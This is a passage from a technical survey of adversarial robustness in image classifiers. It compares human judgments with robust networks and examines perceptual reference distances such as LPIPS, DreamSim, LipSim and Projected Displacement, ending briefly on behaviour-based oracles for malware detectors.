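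A better test uses classifiers that played no part in making the images. Reznik and colleagues ran 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. On average, these matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The study's design did not determine either figure in advance. The best of the 17 classifiers matched a person's choice 73.2% of the time.

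The gap of 14 percentage points probably overstates the disagreement on ordinary photographs. On every image in the study where most people agreed, at least one robust classifier disagreed with them, and classifiers trained in similar ways may share its mistakes, but the images were not selected to make people disagree with each other. The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training moves a network towards human judgments or away from them. Among the 17 robust classifiers, agreement with people had no significant correlation with robust accuracy, although a moderate correlation could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

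Offering only two labels may also matter, since a person who sees neither a lion nor a race car still has to pick one. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement between people and machines depends on the choice of images and answer options, and drops to near chance with suitable controls. But guessing is unlikely to explain the agreement among people in the study by Reznik and colleagues, because when participants said they were certain, the majority vote of the others matched their answers about 93% of the time.

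### The set of images a network confidently labels "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues consider every possible image, not only photograph-like ones such as BigGAN's outputs. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of images the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. To sample the set for "cat", they start from random static and adjust the pixels until the probability of "cat" passes 90%. They then use two measures to estimate the set's dimension from up to a million samples.

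The participation ratio describes how evenly the samples spread across different directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions, then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 2, because the samples vary equally in two directions. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension d of a set from samples. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. This ratio exceeds m with probability 1/mᵈ, so it exceeds 2 for half the samples on a line but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues find the d that best fits the observed ratios. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so for high-dimensional sets the result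 is only a lower bound.

| Images in one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Static adjusted to convince a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Static adjusted to convince the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 or more |

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the standard network's set seems to extend in almost every direction. For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) also found very low dimensions in common image datasets.

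The same thing happened with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a caption. Its set for "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same dimension as its set for a string of random letters, and samples from both looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that it gives rise to adversarial examples, since if the "cat" set fills most of image space, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

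### Does high dimension explain adversarial examples?

To illustrate the argument, Salvatore and colleagues replace the "cat" set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then roughly

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so the full difference remains there and contributes (D − d)/6. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance.

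For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509. In a simulation with half-axes between 6 and 30, it falls to about 50 when d = 3,072. (The formula itself gives about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which is a poor approximation when the axes are so unequal.)

The drop in distance depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but half-axes of 1 would have a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as the 20-dimensional one. Even the large ellipsoid is too far away to explain ordinary attacks. Its squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, which is four times the longest ℓ2 change that fits in the 8/255 ball.

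The more direct evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and the search had to move further from random static to reach them. Salvatore and colleagues plot both trends but don't report correlation coefficients. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the search turned static into recognisable horses, dogs and deer in classes with participation ratios of 140 or less. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, every class had a ratio above 1,300 and the samples looked like noise.

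The 90% threshold complicates these comparisons. Standard networks often assign a probability of 95% or more to photographs they classify correctly, but robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's set, which could make that set look smaller and more distant than a standard network's.

The definition of robust accuracy doesn't support Salvatore and colleagues' conclusion that robustness "cannot be attained" without bringing the dimension down to human levels. Suppose a classifier is perfectly robust around every photograph, and we change it to answer "cat" with full confidence on all static far from any photograph. Its robust accuracy stays at 100%, but a search that starts from static now finds a "cat" set of nearly full dimension. The 18 networks suggest only that robustness and lower dimension tend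 to go together under current training methods. None of these networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, so we don't know whether doing so would make a network more robust.

### Are natural photographs a fair stand-in for human categories?

The comparison in the table uses photographs of cats to stand for all the images that a person would call a cat. People would also call many other images cats, including drawings, cats in strange colours and noisy photographs.

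Strictly speaking, both sets have full dimension. A network's probabilities vary continuously with the pixels, so every image above the 90% threshold is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above it. This is true of every network in the study, however robust. It is also true of people if they still see a cat after any sufficiently faint change to the image. The two measures therefore describe how a particular collection of samples is spread out, which depends on the sampling method.

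For the standard network, the collection is close to pure static, because the search barely has to change its starting image before the network gives it a high probability of "cat". Its participation ratio in the table is 3,060, and a million images of random static would have a ratio of about 3,063. But the network also gives most photographs of cats a high probability of "cat". If we sampled its set by collecting those photographs, as Salvatore and colleagues do for people, we would get a ratio of about 10.

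We can also estimate the effect of including more than photographs on the human side. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130, and found that people tolerate random noise up to an ℓ2 length of about 30. Adding noise of that length to every photograph would raise the participation ratio only from 20 to about 25, because the noise adds very little variance in any one direction.

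Other images have a much larger effect. If a photograph of a cat covers one corner of the frame, a quarter of its area, and random static fills the rest, a person still sees a cat, but a collection of such images would have a ratio of about 600. If the photograph covers only a sixteenth of the frame and is 56 pixels wide, the ratio is about 10,000. The dimension of natural photographs is therefore a poor proxy for the dimension of all the images a person would accept.

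The samples still show a difference that doesn't depend on any estimate of dimension. After a small adjustment to almost any image of static, a standard network will classify it as a cat with high confidence, while a person still sees only static.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested the same kind of mismatch directly on people. They started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network as a natural image did. The network processes the resulting image, called a model metamer, almost identically to the original from that layer onwards. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

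Metamers from the early layers looked much like the original images. For standard networks, those from the last layers often looked like noise, and people classified them at close to chance accuracy. Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers remained less recognisable than natural images in every network.

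How recognisable a network's metamers were depended less on how robust it was than on whether it had been adversarially trained. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with metamer recognisability (ρ = 0.31, P = 0.099). In another comparison, two networks were about equally robust for different reasons, but one had much more recognisable metamers.

A classifier can have one property without the other because the two test opposite directions. Strong-robustness starts from inputs that a person finds close and requires the network to find them close too. A metamer starts from the network's side, since its distance D₁ from the original is nearly zero by construction, and tests whether a person also finds the images alike. A constant classifier is always strong-robust, yet it makes every image a metamer of every other. Robust accuracy rules out constant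 classifiers because it also requires correct labels, but it doesn't test the images far from the original that metamers reveal.

Many of these mismatches are specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that when people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers made for several networks at once can look natural and recognisable, even when they match late layers. The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method to find images that a standard network treats as equivalent, and other networks recognised these far more often than late-layer metamers. A poor result on metamers therefore shows that a network confuses some images that people don't, but it doesn't show how common such images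 are.

### Does robust training bring networks closer to people?

The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues in the previous section is the strongest evidence that classifiers that pass norm-bounded tests sort images as people do. Only the changes generated with robust networks had much effect on people. However, people made the same proportion of errors as a similar robust network only when the changes were about twice as large. A network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 was more like people than one trained at 1, but raising the radius to 10 brought no clear further improvement.

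The method also worked on images unlike those used in training. People chose the intended animal 55% of the time when the starting images were arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) likewise finds that adversarially trained models, but not standard ones, have brain-like responses to small changes.

These findings are compatible with those of Reznik and colleagues. Gaziv and colleagues looked for image changes that would alter a robust network's classification and found that many also altered people's. Reznik and colleagues kept only images that two robust networks classified differently, so at least one network's answer had to differ from any given person's. A network can respond to many of the same changes as a person and still have different category boundaries. Adversarial training seems to remove some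 differences between networks and people, but further gains in robust accuracy have not reliably removed more.

### Small changes also sway people

The changes in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues were large enough to alter the label people gave. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for weaker effects of smaller changes. In one experiment, people saw two copies of a photograph of, say, an omelette. The researchers had altered one copy to make networks favour "cat" and the other to make them favour "truck". Participants had unlimited time to choose the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck.

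People tended to choose the same copy as the networks, and their choices changed with the question. The effect was very small, but it was reliable even when no colour value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. With changes of that size, people agreed with the intended direction on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images. When people had to label a single image, they made relatively few mistakes even after changes of 16 steps.

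If the reference is a label, these results do little to undermine it, because an omelette with a faint trace of cat is still an omelette, and a network that calls it a cat is wrong. These results are a bigger problem for a graded reference such as D₂. A distance of zero between the two copies would ignore a difference that affects people's choices, but a positive distance requires deciding how much a two-point shift should count. The distance also depends on the question, because two copies can differ in how much they resemble a cat and hardly at all in how much they resemble an omelette. As with indiscriminability, the reference has to specify a task and a cut-off.

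Larger changes can alter the label people give an image. When Veerabadran and colleagues allowed changes of 32 steps and showed each image only briefly, people chose the wrong class more often than when the same alteration was applied upside down. Some of this effect remained with unlimited viewing time, when the error rate was 13.5% with the upright alteration and 8.9% with the upside-down one, although the researchers note that the alterations may have hidden useful parts of the image.

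A definition of robustness that uses human judgment as a fixed reference needs a rule for attacks that change that judgment. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until most people who see it for a fifth of a second call it a cat, and a network does too. If the true label is whatever those people answer, the network is right. If the true label is the animal that was photographed, the network and the people are both wrong, and the image is an adversarial example for both. The first rule suits a system that should imitate human perception, and the second suits one that should report what was there.

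Nobody knows how vulnerable people are to adversarial changes in images, because researchers can't compute the most damaging change for a human brain as they can for a network. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 will level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to their estimate for people. But their estimate for people is based on images altered to fool a network, and people would probably score lower on images altered to fool them.

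## What can stand in for human perception as the reference?

An attack may try thousands of altered images before it finds one that fools a classifier, and adversarial training repeats such attacks on every training image. People can't judge that many images, so a perceptual definition of robustness needs a stand-in for human judgment that a computer can evaluate.

A stand-in for human perception can fail in two ways. It can place two images far apart although they look the same to people. A test based on it then misses some changes that people don't notice, so a classifier can pass and still be vulnerable to them. It can also place two images close together although they show different things, in which case a classifier must give both the same label to pass. Researchers have tried three kinds of stand-in.

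| Stand-in | What makes two inputs close | What it requires | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distance | Similar activations in a trained network | A network, sometimes tuned on human ratings | Large studies of human judgments |
| Labelled examples | A change that does not lead towards inputs with other labels | A labelled dataset | None beyond the labels |
| Test of behaviour or meaning | The same observed behaviour, or the same judged meaning | A way to run the program, or a judge of the text | Not needed for programs, essential for text |

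### How LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is the best-known learned distance. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compute it in four steps:

1. Run both images through a network trained on photographs, such as AlexNet, an early image classifier. At each layer and each position in the image, the network produces a list of activations, one for each pattern it detects.
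2. Scale every list to length one.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each entry by a weight, and square the length of the result.
4. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

As a formula,

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(x′))‖²

where p runs over the Nₗ positions in layer l, aₗₚ is the scaled list of activations, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The weights can all be 1, or researchers can fit them to human judgments.

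Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgments on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. In the main test, people saw a patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, compression and the output of image-processing networks. People were consistent with one another 73.9% of the time. Features from three ordinary classification networks matched people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, and ℓ2 distance did so 63.2% of the time. The best of the three networks therefore closes about half the gap between pixel distance and people. (A distance could in principle score above 73.9%. When people split four to one, always picking the popular answer earns 80%, while a randomly chosen person can expect 68%.)

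Fitting a few weights to the human judgments improved agreement slightly. Retraining the whole network on them raised agreement on the kinds of distortion used in training but lowered it on the output of real image-processing software. A distance that fits human judgments on one set of distortions may therefore fit them less well on another. This study included no adversarial changes.

As published, LPIPS is neither a metric nor a pseudometric, because it uses squared lengths, which can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose a network has one layer, one position and two activations, with all weights equal to 1, and three images produce the scaled lists (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The second image is 0.59 from each of the others, but those two are 2 apart. Taking square roots gives 0.77, 0.77 and 1.41, which satisfy the inequality. The square root of LPIPS is always a pseudometric because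 it is the length of the difference between the two images' feature vectors.

The square root of d contains the same information as d, since d is at most ε² exactly when its root is at most ε. The choice between them matters only for proofs that need the triangle inequality. Zhang and colleagues note, citing Tversky, that human similarity judgments may not form a metric either. But LPIPS fails to be a metric because of the squaring, which is unrelated to how people judge similarity. LPIPS is also symmetric, so it cannot reproduce the asymmetries that Tversky found.

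### Robustness within an LPIPS ball

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turn LPIPS into a definition of robustness. They begin with an ideal, a true perceptual distance d* and a threshold below which two images are indistinguishable, which may vary from image to image. Since nobody can compute d*, they replace it with the root form of LPIPS, with all weights equal to 1, and use a single limit ε. An input x′ is a neural perceptual adversarial example for x, whose true label is y, if

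f(x′) ≠ y and ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ ε

where φ collects the scaled activations from all layers. This is the corrupted-instance definition with an LPIPS ball in place of the norm ball, so it still assumes that the true label never changes inside the ball.

The network that supplies φ can be a separate one or the classifier under attack. If it is the classifier, its own distance D₁ becomes the reference, and the test only measures whether the classifier gives one label to images that are close under D₁. A classifier that exaggerated invisible differences could then pass because fewer images would fall inside its ball. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this in their main evaluations by measuring distance with a fixed AlexNet, although they try both options during training.

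An LPIPS ball is harder to search than a norm ball. Close to x, the features change almost linearly, so a small step δ is allowed if ‖Jδ‖ is small, where J is the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel. The allowed steps form an ellipsoid that is long in the directions that barely change the features. Laidlaw and colleagues derive the best step within this ellipsoid and compute that step approximately. Further from x, the ball has no simple shape, and bringing a point back inside it takes an approximate search. Their strongest attack replaces the hard limit during the search with a penalty that grows with the distance beyond ε.

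To check LPIPS distance against human perception, participants were shown two images for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asked whether they were the same. Each pair was either a photograph and an altered copy or two identical images. The altered copies came from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with how often people noticed it (r = 0.94). People called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time.

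This is better evidence for this purpose than the original LPIPS study, because the changes were adversarial. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS could rank the attacks correctly and still be wrong about many individual images. An attacker needs only one such image per photograph. Participants were also asked about visibility, so the study doesn't measure how often a change within the limit alters the label people would give.

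Perceptual adversarial training attacks the network within the LPIPS ball during training. The table gives accuracy on 100 of the ImageNet classes. The spatial attack shifts parts of the image slightly. The column for all five attacks counts a photograph as correct only if the classifier withstands the ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial, recolouring and compression attacks on it.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | All five | Strongest LPIPS attack |
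|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Perceptual training more than doubled the best earlier accuracy against all five attacks together, even though it used none of them in training. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by measuring the altered images. Attacks that people notice at about the same rate can have very different ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lengths, so a norm ball large enough to hold all of them would be huge. Their LPIPS distances are similar, so one moderate LPIPS ball holds nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training reached 27.8% accuracy against four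 attacks, compared with 21.4% for a network trained directly on those four.

These results support the claim that an LPIPS ball covers more of the changes people overlook than a norm ball does. They also show that classifiers are far from meeting the new definition. Under the strongest attack within the LPIPS limit, the best ImageNet classifier in the study labels 2.4% of photographs correctly, and the best CIFAR-10 classifier 9.8%. The definition excludes some conspicuous attacks, such as a bright sticker that covers part of an object but leaves it recognizable.

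### DreamSim and whole images

LPIPS compares images position by position, so it responds mostly to colour and texture. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, wanted a distance that also reflects layout, pose and content. Their distance runs each image through three large vision networks, joins the outputs into one vector f(x), and takes

d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

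The researchers tuned the networks on human judgments of generated images. They produced 100,000 sets of three images from prompts such as "An image of a [category]" and asked people which of two images was more like the third. They kept a set only as long as everyone who saw it agreed, and required at least six votes. After ten rounds, 20,019 sets remained, with an average of seven votes each. On sets held back for testing, DreamSim chose the same image as people 96.16% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the three networks before tuning.

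That percentage is not comparable with the 68.9% for LPIPS features in the earlier study. Four fifths of the original sets dropped out, most presumably because somebody disagreed, so the test covers only comparisons on which people are unanimous. Most of the images also differ in obvious ways, such as the pose of an animal, whereas adversarial robustness usually concerns an image and a nearly identical copy. A separate test by Fu and colleagues comes closer, since people had to judge whether two briefly shown images were identical. Among the distances they compared, those that did well on one test also tended to do well on the other.

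Tuning made the distance match human judgments better on low-level distortions but worse on a dataset in which people compare objects from different categories. As with the omelettes in the previous section, similarity depends on the question being asked, so a reference tuned to appearance may work poorly for some classification tasks.

Like LPIPS, DreamSim violates the triangle inequality. Its distance is 1 − cos, which for unit vectors equals half the squared length of their difference, so the three vectors in the earlier example are at distances 0.29, 0.29 and 1. As with LPIPS, taking the square root of the distance gives a pseudometric.

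### References that an attacker can fool

Both distances come from neural networks, which tiny changes can mislead. This makes the definition partly circular, because the reference has the same weakness it is supposed to measure.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took sets of three images, a reference and two distorted copies, on which a distance ranked the copies as people did. They then looked for imperceptible changes that would reverse the distance's ranking. Standard gradient attacks succeeded on about 80% of sets for LPIPS and about 30% for ℓ2. Changing a single pixel reversed the ranking of the AlexNet version of LPIPS on 82% of sets. A reversal is not always a defect, because any continuous distance has near-ties that a small change can reverse. The ℓ2 reversals are all of this kind, since a change of length r alters an ℓ2 distance by at most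 r. LPIPS fails far more often because a small change to an image can change the LPIPS distance a lot.

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues ran a similar attack on DreamSim and on LipSim, the imitation described earlier. The table shows how often each metric matched human judgments after the attack changed the reference image by the given ℓ2 distance.

| Length of the change | LipSim | DreamSim | DINO, one of DreamSim's three networks |
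|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.58% | 96.16% | 94.52% |
| 0.5 | 82.89% | 46.27% | 81.91% |
| 1.0 | 79.82% | 16.66% | 59.04% |
| 2.0 | 72.20% | 0.93% | 19.29% |
| 3.0 | 61.84% | 0.93% | 6.35% |

A change with an L2 norm of 2, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by 1.3 steps out of 255. Of the three metrics, DreamSim is the most accurate without an attack, but it is also the easiest to fool.

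A second attack tried to maximize the DreamSim distance between an altered photograph and its original. Changes of length 1 raised the average distance from 0 to about 0.6. A later study of ImageNet found an average distance of roughly 0.5 between two photographs of different classes. An invisible change can therefore move a photograph farther from its original, by DreamSim's measure, than a typical photograph of a different class. A guarantee for all images within a DreamSim distance of 0.25 would exclude such changes, so a classifier could meet it and still fail on an image that nobody can tell from the original.

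The opposite error, placing different-looking images close together, matters when an attack searches inside a perceptual ball. The search can return any image in the ball that the classifier gets wrong, including images that people would also label differently. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS with an ordinary AlexNet failed to separate attacks that preserve the human label from attacks that change it, but separated them well when an adversarially trained network replaced AlexNet. This fits the finding that adversarial training also made metamers more recognisable.

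Those findings also suggest that DreamSim is more prone to this error than LPIPS. LPIPS includes early layers, and images that match in an early layer usually look alike. DreamSim uses only the networks' final outputs, where Feather and colleagues found the least recognisable metamers. Nobody seems to have directly compared the two distances on this error.

### Making the reference robust

Several groups have tried to make perceptual distances more robust without proving that they are. According to Ghazanfari and colleagues, E-LPIPS averages over random transformations of the images, R-LPIPS trains the distance adversarially, and another version adds filters so that shifting an image by one pixel has less effect.

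Center smoothing does come with a proof. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the centre of a ball that encloses at least half of the results. The proof uses the triangle inequality. Ghazanfari and colleagues object that perceptual distances generally don't satisfy it, so the method has to use an approximation and its bound becomes very loose. This problem looks avoidable for LPIPS and DreamSim, because one could certify the square root of the distance, which satisfies the inequality, and then square the resulting bound. The method would still need to sample many noisy copies of every image.

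LipSim's feature map f has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to pixel ℓ2, as explained earlier. Every output also has length one, which makes it possible to certify the distance's rankings. Suppose the distance ranks image x₁ as closer to x than x₀ is. For vectors of length one, the gap between the two distances is

d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁) = ⟨f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₀)⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Changing x by δ moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖, so the gap shrinks by at most ‖δ‖ × ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖. The ranking is therefore safe from every change shorter than

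(d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)) / ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖

If the gap is 0.1 and the features of x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, the safe radius is 0.2.

The version trained for the largest margins agrees with people on 82.89% of unaltered sets. It provably agrees with them on 66.39% within an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, 44.90% within 0.28 and 23.46% within 0.42. These radii are small, since a change of length 0.42 spread evenly over a photograph moves each value by less than a third of a colour step. The proofs are probably also far from tight. A version that scores 85.58% without an attack has a certified score of only 11.18% at 0.42, while the score under attack in the table above is 82.89% at 0.5.

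The certificate measures the attacker's change in pixel ℓ2, even though LipSim is meant to replace that kind of distance. Pixel ℓ2 is still reasonable for very small changes because they are invisible. Any good reference should barely react to them, and a Lipschitz bound ensures this. But the bound does not stop LipSim from assigning a small distance to images that look different. The evidence against that kind of error is LipSim's agreement with people on the tested images, and no proof extends this agreement to other images.

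### A reference built from labelled examples

An alternative to imitating perception is to measure how far a change moves an input towards another input with a different label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a threat function called Projected Displacement.

A direction u (a vector of length one) is unsafe at x if moving far enough from x along u reaches an input with a different true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance along u at which the label first changes. The threat of a change δ at x is

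PD(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

The dot product ⟨δ, u⟩ measures how far δ advances along u, and dividing by g expresses this as a fraction of the way to the boundary. A change that advances in no unsafe direction has a threat of zero. The outer maximum selects the most threatening direction, so a change that is safe in most directions can still be unsafe overall.

Suppose the inputs are points (a, b) in a plane, with the label "positive" when b is above 0, and x = (0, 1). Writing δ_b for the upward part of the change, the formula works out to

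PD(x, δ) = (‖δ‖ − δ_b) / 2

Moving straight down by 1 reaches the boundary and has a threat of 1, while moving straight up any distance has a threat of 0. Moving sideways by 2 also has a threat of 1, even though it brings x no closer to the boundary, because the move is partly along the diagonal directions that lead down to it. The changes with a threat of at most 1 lead to the points on or above the parabola b = a²/4, which touches the boundary directly below x.

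Muthukumar and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A change that reaches a different true label never has a threat below 1, so the true labelling is robust at every threat level below 1. Any classifier that isn't robust at those levels must mislabel some input. The definition avoids the conflict between robustness and correctness that large norm balls create. In doing so, it leaves out some harmless changes, as the sideways move shows.

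The exact version requires the true label of every possible input, so the practical version uses stored training examples instead, up to 50 from each class. For each stored example z with a different label from x, it treats the direction from x to z as unsafe and assumes that the label changes halfway. The threat becomes

PD(x, δ) = max over z of max( 2⟨δ, z − x⟩ / ‖z − x‖², 0 )

Each stored example rules out everything beyond a flat boundary, so the changes below a given threat form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. Threat also grows in proportion to the length of a change. Shrinking a change that exceeds the threat limit therefore brings it back within the limit, which is much simpler than returning it to an LPIPS or DreamSim ball.

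Rearranging the inequality shows that, at a limit of 1, the practical version allows a change exactly when x + δ is at least as close to x, in ℓ2 distance, as to every stored example with another label. The reference still depends on pixel distance, but it compares distances with one another instead of setting a fixed radius.

### Direction, place and symmetry

Let x = (0, 0), and suppose the stored examples with other labels are (4, 0) and (0, 10). The threat of a change (p, q) is the largest of p/2, q/5 and 0. Moving 3 to the right has a threat of 1.5, moving 3 up has a threat of 0.6, and moving 3 to the left or down has a threat of 0. The allowed region at a limit of 1 contains every point with p ≤ 2 and q ≤ 5, so it extends without end to the left and downwards. No norm produces such a region, because a norm gives δ and −δ the same length.

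The threat of a move also depends on where it starts. Moving 1.8 to the right has a threat of 0.9 from (0, 0) and 1.2 from (1, 0), which is closer to the stored example on the right.

Threat need not be symmetric. Suppose (−3, 0) has the same label as (0, 0). The step from (0, 0) to (−3, 0) leads away from both stored examples and has a threat of 0. The reverse step points directly at (4, 0), which is 7 away from (−3, 0), so its threat is 2 × 3/7, or about 0.86. The triangle inequality can also fail. The step from (0, 0) to (0, −4) has a threat of 0, and so does the step from (0, −4) to (2, −6), because it is perpendicular to the direction from (0, −4) to (4, 0). But the direct step from (0, 0) to (2, −6) has a threat of 1.

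Projected Displacement is therefore neither a metric nor a pseudometric, and taking a root would not make it one. Its asymmetry depends on where the stored examples lie, unlike the asymmetry that Tversky found in people.

The practical version no longer guarantees that the true labelling is robust. Suppose inputs are single numbers, the label changes at 5, and the stored examples are 0 and 10. An input at 4 may move as far as 7, halfway to the stored 10. An input at 6, which has the other label, may move as far as 3. Their allowed regions overlap between 3 and 7, so no classifier can be robust for both inputs. The true labelling is robust for neither, because each can cross 5.

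### Projected Displacement on photographs

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether the threat function separates safe changes from unsafe ones on ImageNet. For safe changes, they applied 30 kinds of common corruption, such as blur, noise, fog and compression, to 5,000 photographs at five levels of severity. For unsafe changes, they used the full difference between two photographs of different classes. They compared average threat under Projected Displacement, DreamSim, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

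Under ℓ∞, many corruptions are as large as the unsafe changes, so any limit that excludes the unsafe ones also excludes much of the blur and noise. With either Projected Displacement or DreamSim, a limit can exclude the average unsafe change and still admit most corruptions. Severe weather and digital effects, such as heavy fog, score high under both, which the researchers attribute to the loss of most of the information in the picture. Projected Displacement needs no pretrained network or human ratings, so it could also be used for data that people find hard to compare by eye.

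Under the formula, random noise has a low threat because it barely moves a photograph toward any stored example. Noise of ℓ2 length 100 on a photograph with 150,528 values moves it only about 0.26 in a typical fixed direction. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the noise has a threat of a few hundredths unless a stored example is unusually close.

However, the unsafe changes in this test were very easy to recognise because each replaced the whole photograph. A short change that alters the label is harder to recognise. The threat of any change is at most twice its length divided by the distance to the nearest stored example with another label. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, changes of length 30 overturned most people's answers. Such a change can have a threat above 1 only if a stored example with another label lies within 60 of the photograph, less than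 half the typical distance, and the change points almost straight at it. At the recommended limit, Projected Displacement would probably class most of these changes as safe. The same problem arises with the change of length 19 that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple.

The comparison involved no human participants, so the evidence consists of dataset labels and the assumption that the corruptions preserve them. DreamSim separates the two groups about equally well, but it used human ratings. The comparison also tested both distances only on averages over ordinary corruptions. A test on changes designed to alter human labels would be more informative.

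Two variants add information about the task. One counts only the pixels inside a mask that marks the object. In one example, the mask lowers the threat of a change confined to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raises the threat of a change confined to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. The other uses a hierarchy of classes, so that a change from one breed of hound towards another has a higher threat than an equally large change towards a fire engine. A classifier is therefore allowed to change its answer sooner when an image moves towards a closely related class.

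The researchers also re-tested six robust classifiers at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, with an added limit on Projected Displacement. The best classifier's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and the lowest-ranked one's rose from 4% to 17%. Some rise was inevitable, because the extra limit only removes options from the attacker. The attack also searched the ℓ∞ ball first and then moved the result inside the second limit, so an attack designed for both limits might lower the new figures.

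### Programs whose behaviour must stay the same

Human perception is irrelevant to some classifiers. A malware detector labels files harmful or harmless, and an attacker wants to alter a harmful file so that it evades detection but still does its damage. The attacker may add a megabyte of unused data, which is an enormous change in bytes, or rename every variable, as long as the file's behaviour stays the same.

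Wang and colleagues' example of an exact but slow oracle fits this case. The oracle runs a file x in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no harm, and produces a record T(x) of what the file does, such as which files it deletes and which addresses it contacts. Two files x and x′ are equivalent if T(x) = T(x′). If the sandbox always gives the same record for the same file, this is an equivalence relation, so it is transitive, whereas "looks the same" may not be. A graded version can count the actions by which two records differ, which gives a pseudometric rather than a metric because two different files can produce the same record.

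If the true label depends only on the record, a classifier that computes its answer from T(x) alone is robust to every change that leaves the record intact, and it has no unnecessary features in Wang and colleagues' sense. Designers give up this guarantee when they replace the sandbox with features that are faster to read, as in the PDF classifiers described earlier.

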